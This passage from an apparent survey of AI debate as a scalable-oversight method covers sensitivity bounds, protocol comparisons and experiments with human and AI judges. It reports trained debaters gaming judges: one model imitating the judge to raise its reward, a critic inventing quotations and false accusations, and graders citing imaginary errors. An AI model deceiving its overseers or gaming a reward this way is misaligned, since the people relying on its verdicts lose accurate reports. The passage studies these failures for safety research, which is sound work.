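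These definitions quantify the asymmetry between finding a flaw and ruling one out. Suppose a program has $q$ modules and is safe if all of them are sound. If Alice says all are sound, an error about any one module would overturn her conclusion. Each module is then a sensitive block by itself and needs weight 1, so the sensitivity is $q$.

If Alice says instead that module 7 is unsound and the others are sound, her conclusion can change to "sound" only if her answer about module 7 changes. Weight 1 on that module is enough, so the sensitivity is 1. Bob picks module 7, because if Alice is wrong about the program, she is wrong about that module. Naming several unsound modules doesn't raise the sensitivity, because all of those answers would have to be wrong for the program to be sound.

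*All Classical Adversary Methods are Equivalent for Total Functions* (2017) uses separate symbols for the largest value of this measure over the inputs with answer "yes" and over those with answer "no". For the question "are all $q$ modules sound?", these values are $q$ and 1. After $d$ levels of splitting, the value for the claim that every part is sound is $q^d$, which is the same as checking everything. The value for the claim that one part is unsound is still 1.

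| What Alice claims | Sensitivity per split | Cost after $d$ splits |
|---|---|---|
| A named part is unsound | 1 | 1 |
| Two thirds of the evidence supports her | 4 | $4^d$ |
| 50 out of 99 pieces of evidence support her | 50 | $50^d$ |
| All $q$ parts are sound | $q$ | $q^d$ |

When "there is" and "for all" alternate, each side has to cover every option at only half the levels. Consider a game of $d$ moves, with $d$ even and $q$ options at each move. To show that the first player can force a win, Alice names one good move on each of the first player's turns, with sensitivity 1, and covers all $q$ replies on each of the other turns, with sensitivity $q$. Someone who argues that the first player cannot win does the reverse. The sensitivities at successive levels multiply, so both arguments have a total sensitivity of $q^{d/2}$. For ten options and six moves, this is 1,000, compared with a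 million if every level had sensitivity $q$. Alternation gives the two answers equal sensitivity, just as it gave them equal standing in long debates with unlimited debaters.

Alice's defeat doesn't necessarily mean that the opposite answer is correct. If the program is safe, she loses by saying "safe" because her argument is too sensitive, and by saying "unsafe" because the module she names turns out to be sound. Bob's objection about sensitivity refutes her argument but not her answer, so the judge should draw no conclusion about the program's safety from that kind of defeat. Training would still punish Alice for giving the correct answer.

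### No better protocol without looking inside the judge

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better if human judgement is a black box. They combine the judge and an honest Bob into a single checker, show it Alice's whole tree of sub-claims, and let it question her freely. If every split has sensitivity at least $\rho$, a checker that is right with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ must put at least

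$$(1-2\varepsilon)\,\rho^d$$

questions to the human oracle.

The proof generalises the argument about one harmful reply among a billion. We choose a sensitive block at random, with probability proportional to its weight $w_B$ for the whole tree. Each question at the bottom of the tree belongs to the chosen block with probability at most $\rho^{-d}$. So for any checker that asks $m$ questions, there is a block it hits with probability at most $m\rho^{-d}$. Changing the human's answers on that block reverses the correct conclusion, but the checker rarely detects the change. For the billion replies, $\rho^d=2^{30}$ and $\varepsilon=1/3$ give about 358 million questions, as before.

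The bound holds for every tree, not just a few contrived ones, but it assumes that the questions at the bottom are all different. If all $q$ sub-claims reduced to the same question, one judgement would settle them all.

Doubly-efficient debate can settle the same tree with one question from the judge. This is consistent with the lower bound because Bob then has to predict up to $q^d$ human judgements himself, and the bound counts his queries to the oracle too. The bound applies to the total that the honest side has to examine, however that work is divided between a person and an AI system.

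In this setting, the lower bound confirms what Barnes and Christiano suspected, since weighted random checking is as good as any method up to a constant factor. Bob only solves a linear program and tosses coins, so the judge's computer could do his job, much as in the one-prover protocols for robust computations. An opponent is useful only if it knows something about where the flaws are likely to be. The rules let Bob go straight to a flaw he has spotted, because an honest Alice wins no matter how he chooses.

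Li and colleagues suggest that a protocol might get past the barrier by exploiting Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, or by assuming some structure in human judgement. They think the methods behind IP = PSPACE are unlikely to carry over, because the judge would need something like the program code of a human being.

### The two protocols compared

| | Prover-estimator debate | The protocol of Li and colleagues |
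|---|---|---|
| Bob's task | Estimate the probability of every combination of answers | Measure sensitivity, then sample |
| Who picks the next sub-claim | Alice | Bob |
| Protection against a false answer | On average over many questions | On every question |
| Equilibrium | Bob replies to a fixed Alice | Honest play is best against any opponent |
| Alice's argument is unstable | Bob can keep her reward small | Alice loses at once |

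The newer protocol improves on prover-estimator debate in most respects. Honesty is a *dominant strategy* for both debaters, so neither has to know what the other will do, and Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. Bob also doesn't have to judge any sub-claims, whereas in prover-estimator debate he needs probabilities that Alice cannot improve on, and the theorem doesn't explain how to find them.

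Both protocols still require an honest Alice to know the answers to her own sub-claims. In both, the reward for honesty and the chance of catching a lie also shrink like $\rho^{-d}$ as arguments get deeper. At $\rho=4$ and ten splits, a dishonest Alice may get caught in only about one debate in a million.

### Questions that remain out of reach

Splitting a computation of $T$ steps in half turns the claim that it is correct into two claims that must both be true. The sensitivity is 2 at each of the $\log T$ levels, and these factors multiply to $2^{\log T}=T$, so these protocols save nothing. The same applies to any mathematical proof in which every step is needed. A majority can also be so narrow that a few mistakes would reverse it, even if Alice reports it correctly.

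Honest arguments in ordinary language may be just as fragile. In the physics debates of Barnes and Christiano, two honest argument trees had about 30 claims each when they were less than half complete. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident in a single claim to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

A few essential premises add little to an argument's sensitivity. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems, notes that most real arguments contain at least one unstable point, such as an interpretation of the question on which everything else depends. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, adding one essential premise to a two-thirds majority raises the sensitivity from 4 to 5, because the premise needs weight 1 of its own. Adding a hundred would raise it to 104.

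#### What redundancy can and cannot add

Brown-Cohen and Irving reported in 2025 that an argument has a stable version whenever enough independent evidence supports each of its basic claims. Their method, which goes back to John von Neumann, replaces each claim with a majority vote. Suppose a machine has ten parts, and a test of any part gives the wrong result 10 per cent of the time. With one test per part, the chance of at least one error is 65 per cent. With nine independent tests per part and a majority vote, the chance that at least one of the ten votes is wrong falls to about 0.9 per cent.

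That calculation assumes the errors are independent, whereas the corrected definition of stability allows them to coincide. If nine tests are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors always come in groups of five, the majority can be wrong 18 per cent of the time. Under the corrected definition, the votes therefore make the ten-part argument more sensitive, because each part contributes $9/5$ instead of 1 and the total rises from 10 to 18. Repeating the evidence for each part does not strengthen the argument against an opponent who may assume the worst about how the errors are related.

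Independence is also hard to establish. UK AISI warns that an AI system could offer many pieces of evidence that look independent but come from the same source, which would make a judge overconfident. Human judges share biases, so adding more judges does not necessarily help. UK AISI wants theorems showing when redundancy can stabilize an unstable argument in ordinary language, as error correction does for computations.

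Redundancy reduces sensitivity if every flaw would show up in many places. Suppose any leak in a program would make at least 25 out of 100 tests fail. Alice can then argue that the program is safe because fewer than 25 tests fail. If she says that none do, her conclusion can be wrong only if at least 25 of her answers are wrong, so the sensitivity is $100/25=4$. Low-degree polynomials spread errors in the same way, but Irving pointed out that they do not help here, because Alice would have to know the answers at all the extra points.

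*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters give machine-checked proofs of mathematical sub-claims, where every step matters, and debate the claims that rest on many uncertain observations. Pfau proposed a test case that fits neither category well. The debaters can see a textbook's proof but the judge cannot, and they debate whether the proof uses a certain theorem. The answer depends on what makes a proof natural, and Pfau could not say what independent evidence of naturalness would look like.

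Showing that a whole program is safe is even harder. The rule about 25 failing tests has to hold for every possible leak, and the contractor's back door is an exception. It leaks only when someone enters the secret phrase, so all 100 tests pass and Alice's answers are all correct, but her conclusion is false.

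## How far the classes describe real judges and real debaters

The theorems about PSPACE and NEXP assume optimal play, which can be far beyond any real machine. In the comments on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, one reader argued that such theorems cannot establish the safety of any system people could build.

### The objection from physical computability

The argument has three premises:

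1. People cannot build physical machines that solve problems outside P.
2. At equilibrium, when every player uses its best strategy, debate and the other schemes on Hubinger's list would solve problems outside P.
3. The existing arguments for the safety of these schemes concern their behaviour at equilibrium.

The first two premises imply that no physical machine can play the equilibrium strategies. Together with the third, they imply that the existing arguments do not show that a machine trained by one of these schemes is safe. The commenter noted that this argument assumes P ≠ PSPACE. It also does not show whether such a machine would be unsafe.

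On the first premise, another commenter pointed out that computers do run algorithms for problems outside P, though these take far too long on large inputs. The solver that refuted the Pythagorean formula is an example, since unsatisfiability is probably outside P. The premise is plausible if it means that no machine can solve such a problem at every size with reasonable resources. In that form, it doesn't rule out machines answering the particular questions people want to ask.

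One reply was that the classes are only an analogy. If P stands for whatever people can do unaided, the first premise means that no machine can solve a problem that people cannot, which is hard to believe. The objector had taken the post literally and thought that AI could give only a polynomial speedup over humans. Hubinger answered that the assumptions were there to make the proofs work, and that the results are "something like analogies" for how powerful each scheme is in theory. Another commenter found the analogy more convincing for debate than for the other schemes. The debate proof works by narrowing down a disagreement, which is also why one might expect debate to reward honesty in practice. The proofs for the other schemes simulate a computer step by step, which nobody expects a trained system to do.

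A second reply was that results about optimal play are still informative. The commenter trusts a learning algorithm more if someone has proved that it would reach the best policy with infinite resources. This is reasonable, since a protocol that rewards lying even at the optimum would be a poor place to start. But such a proof doesn't show how quickly the guarantee weakens as play gets worse. Another participant accepted that and concluded that the schemes need guarantees that hold away from equilibrium. Doubly-efficient debate gives such a guarantee for the questions it covers, because its honest debaters need only polynomial time once they have any required witness.

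P is a poor model of what people can do, partly because it describes how running time grows with input size, while people have fixed limits. A problem is also in P whenever a fast algorithm for it exists, even if nobody knows the algorithm. One commenter imagined an AI system that invents a new method for calculating the efficiency of a wind turbine. The problem was already in P, but nobody had written the program. A judge can therefore fail at problems well within P, and a machine can far surpass the judge while solving only problems in P.

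### Judges who carry out a check wrongly

The theorems assume that judges follow the rules without error. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) drops that assumption for a person who questions a single language model. The person chooses a check, the model supplies the details, and each passed check adds evidence. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold fixed in advance, and rejects it as soon as a check fails. If the allotted rounds run out first, the person rejects the claim by default.

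How often a check lets a false claim pass, and how often the person carries out the check wrongly, must be determined outside the theory. Zhang and colleagues prove that, given bounds on both rates, the probability that the person accepts a false claim does not exceed a chosen limit, whatever the model says. For a true claim, the model must answer adequately and the person must check correctly in each round. The guaranteed probability of accepting the claim is the product of the probabilities that both happen in each round.

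Suppose a model outputs $C$ as the product of two large matrices $A$ and $B$. A person can check this by picking a random column vector $r$ of 0s and 1s and comparing $A(Br)$ with $Cr$, without multiplying $A$ by $B$. If $C$ is wrong, the two results differ for at least half of the possible vectors. If the person also mistakenly passes 2 per cent of the checks that should fail and, in the worst case, never makes the opposite mistake, a false product passes one check with probability at most 51 per cent.

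| Checks required | False product accepted, at most | True product accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 98% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.12% | 82% |

More checks protect against false claims, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail. A rejection may mean that the claim is false, that the person made a mistake or that time ran out, so it doesn't refute the claim.

Random checks rarely find an isolated flaw, and checking everything gives more chances for error. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference organiser who checks a schedule for conflicts. If the schedule has 200 requirements and the organiser has a 2 per cent chance of error on each, one pass through the list would reject a correct schedule 98 per cent of the time. If an opponent has to name the violated requirement, the organiser makes only one check and so at most one mistake. A dishonest opponent,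 however, would name the requirement that the organiser is most likely to misread.

Nobody has measured these error rates for people using the protocol. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which a second language model played the person and rejected most of the wrong answers that the first model was instructed to defend. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2020 experiment by William Saunders and others, in which each human judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges found some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

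### Pixels and physics problems

Irving and colleagues tested debate in 2018 with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from six random non-black pixels, which it did with 59.4 per cent accuracy. Two programs saw the whole image. One named the right digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six. Neither could misreport a pixel, but the program defending the wrong digit could choose misleading pixels. The judge then chose whichever of the two digits fitted the pixels better.

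The honest program won on 88.9 per cent of the images, even though the liar got credit if any of the nine wrong digits would have worked. With four pixels, the judge was right 48.2 per cent of the time without debate and 85.2 per cent with it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because without debate the judge had to choose among ten digits, and with debate between only two. In a second version, the liar did not commit to a digit and won if the judge picked any of the nine wrong ones. The honest program then won 74.4 per cent of the time with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four.

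Most of the successful lies claimed that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because debaters could reveal only non-black pixels. The claim that a 5 is an 8 had a short refutation, a black pixel where an 8 has a stroke, but the rules didn't allow the honest debater to reveal it.

The physics debates of 2020 used human debaters and paid judges. Barnes and Christiano wanted judges who could reason but knew less than the debaters, so they accepted people who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong. As far as they could tell, for every physics question they were studying, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument, meaning one whose flaw neither side can locate. In their examples, there seemed to be no easier way to find the flaw than to read every claim.

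They did not report how often such arguments won, or whether judges did worse when the right answer was "no". When a commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "Not systematically". The debates are good evidence that people can write obfuscated arguments about real subjects, but they don't show how often an honest debater would lose to one.

### Whether debate corrects a human judge

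In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected decisions from 507 people on scientific and technical topics that few people know well, such as mirror life. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single adviser argued for one of the statements, accuracy did not improve (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after).

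Debate changed people's minds in the right direction, but their accuracy of 57.6 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent that guessing would give. A weighted vote among several judges did better, rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance. Because every debate set a true statement against a false one, the experiment could not show whether "yes" or "no" answers fare worse.

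Carro and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, a risk that a more varied panel might reduce.

### Missed flaws and invented ones

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) measured both kinds of mistake in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model proposed a solution, a copy of that model acted as critic and either agreed or objected, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test, all with answers that a computer could check. For comparison, the proposer also defended its solution without a critic.

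The table gives each kind of mistake as a percentage of all debates. Each arrow points from the judge's error rate without a critic to the rate with one.

| Debater / judge | Critic missed a flaw | Critic invented a flaw | Judge accepted a wrong answer | Judge rejected a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash, puzzles | 8.3 | 0.8 | 18.3 → 8.3 | 0.8 → 0.0 |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5, puzzles | 20.2 | 1.7 | 27.7 → 18.5 | 2.5 → 0.8 |
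| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B, code | 7.2 | 3.5 | 16.0 → 8.7 | 3.5 → 3.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B, code | 17.3 | 3.0 | 13.5 → 13.5 | 4.6 → 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code | 13.0 | 10.7 | 13.3 → 14.9 | 10.3 → 7.5 |

Most of the proposed solutions were right, so these percentages understate the error rate on the wrong ones. The critics missed the flaw in 22 to 53 per cent of the wrong solutions, but objected to only 1 to 16 per cent of the right ones. With the larger Qwen models, the judge accepted about a third of the wrong programs and rejected about one in twenty of the right ones. Errors were therefore much more common when the true answer was "no" than when it was "yes".

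Here "no" is the answer with the short certificate, a single failing input, but these critics often didn't find one. The result therefore only appears to be the opposite of what the complexity classes suggest.

Judges caught some of the false refutations. In the last row, the critic invented a flaw in 10.7 per cent of debates but the judge rejected a right answer in only 7.5 per cent, so the judge must have dismissed an invented flaw in at least 3.2 per cent of debates. Invented flaws were rarer in the puzzles, where an objection has to fit several worked examples. In the programming problems, critics typically invented flaws by tracing the code incorrectly, and a judge who does not run the code can easily believe such a trace.

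Debate improved the judge's overall performance in the first three rows and made no clear difference in the other two. In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. The gpt-oss judge became less careful when it had a critic. It did its own checking for 67–82 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but for only 16–31 per cent with one. These shares come from another AI model's reading of the transcripts, and no person checked that reading. A later version of the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), adds mathematics problems and describes the condition for debate to help as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

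In the successful pairings, letting the debaters reply to each other after their opening statements left the judge's verdict unchanged 94 to 99 per cent of the time. The first criticism provided nearly all the benefit, although in theory each extra turn may let a judge settle harder questions.

### When debaters learn to win

Those models had no training in debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to win debates, using a weaker Gemini model as a fixed judge. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) Alice solved a competition-style mathematics problem, Bob criticised her solution, and the judge voted eight times on whether her final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. The researchers knew the correct answers but did not use them in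 this training.

Without Bob, Alice learned to deceive the judge. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of her solutions contained remarks that imitated the judge or Bob. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then declined. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training without Bob and training on the correct answers. The stable accuracy is more useful than the higher peak, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

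Bob also learned to deceive the judge. In early runs without a word limit, his criticisms grew long and he won on almost every problem, presumably including many that Alice had solved correctly. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and restricting it to fewer than fifty words, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made the weakened judge more reliable and restored her accuracy almost to its level with the normal judge. An extra turn can therefore help when the judge is weak and the critic has learned to deceive it.

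The main measure of the judge's performance combines wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected solutions into one score, so it doesn't show which error was more common. Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment on easier problems, in which the critic misled the judge with spurious criticism. The judge in that experiment rejected a growing share of correct solutions (true "yes" answers) as training went on. In one version, the critic first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the final turn, when the other debater could no longer reply. The solutions still became more accurate, apparently because the judge was more likely to accept a correct one than a wrong one. The result comes from only a few training runs, but it shows that debate can produce better answers even while the judge's verdicts become less reliable.

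In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the Gemini experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob may lie. They keep only Alice's first answer after training and want it to withstand the strongest possible attack. Bob has an advantage because he sees her solution before he writes his criticism. They worry that limiting him may also suppress genuine objections, since a subtle error can take more than 150 words to explain.

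In another test, Kenton and colleagues separated Bob's ability to recognize a wrong solution from his ability to convince the judge. They gave him a reward based on the correct answers. He learned to classify solutions accurately when that was his only task, but he improved only slowly when he had to persuade the judge of the correct verdict. Complexity theory leaves out this difficulty because its judge accepts any valid certificate it is given.

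### A first trial of prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, Bob gives probabilities for Alice's sub-claims instead of having to find the false one. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small Llama models to play both roles on multiple-choice questions about long passages. A stronger model judged the final sub-claims. Alice and Bob started as copies of the same model, which had one billion parameters in the main experiment and three or eight billion in others.

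Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and in a sample debate his probabilities stayed close to one half even though he could read the passage. Alice's behaviour hardly changed during training, and her average reward was mostly negative. Her sub-claims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theorem do not automatically produce a strategy that models can learn. This describes their runs fairly, but their view that the failure is structural, and not just a matter of scale, goes further than the evidence. The theorem assumes that an honest Alice can break her claim into relevant sub-claims and answer them correctly, which these models could not do. The debates were also short, and the experiment did not measure obfuscation, false refutations or separate error rates for "yes"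 and "no". It therefore provides little evidence about how the protocol would work with debaters capable of playing it.

### Checking the criticism itself

A critic can reach the right verdict for an invented reason. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, ran into this problem when they trained a model to grade mathematical proofs. The grader listed the errors in a proof and gave it a score $s'$ of 0, 0.5 or 1. If human experts had given it the score $s$, the grader's reward was

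$$1-|s'-s|.$$

A grader rewarded only for the score it gives, and not for its reasons, can correctly reject a proof without refuting it. If a proof contains an error on page three, a grader that gives it 0 because of an imaginary error on page one still receives the full reward.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second grader to check whether the alleged errors existed and justified the score. They multiplied the first grader's reward by the second's mark, so that it was no longer rewarded for inventing errors. The average mark for the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. The second grader awarded these marks itself, so part of the improvement may reflect its own preferences.

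Checking an alleged error is easier than finding one, for the same reason that the judge in a single-step check has less to do than Bob. Shao and colleagues used this to label new proofs without human help:

1. The first grader examines each proof many times.
2. Whenever it reports an error, the second grader checks the report several times and takes a majority vote.
3. If enough of the reports with the lowest score survive, the proof receives that score.
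4. If no report of an error survives, the proof counts as correct.
5. The remaining cases go to human experts or are left out.

Under the fourth rule, a proof is labelled "correct" by default, and "flawed" only if someone has pointed out an error and others have confirmed it. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert opinion, but that finding combines sound and flawed proofs, so it doesn't show whether the default favours one kind of mistake.

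The resulting model used the same approach on competition problems, revising its proofs until one passed 64 examinations or it had completed 16 rounds. Human experts confirmed that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. If each examination has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding a given error, all 64 will miss it about once in 850 cases. But a single model performs all the examinations, so an error it cannot detect may pass all 64.
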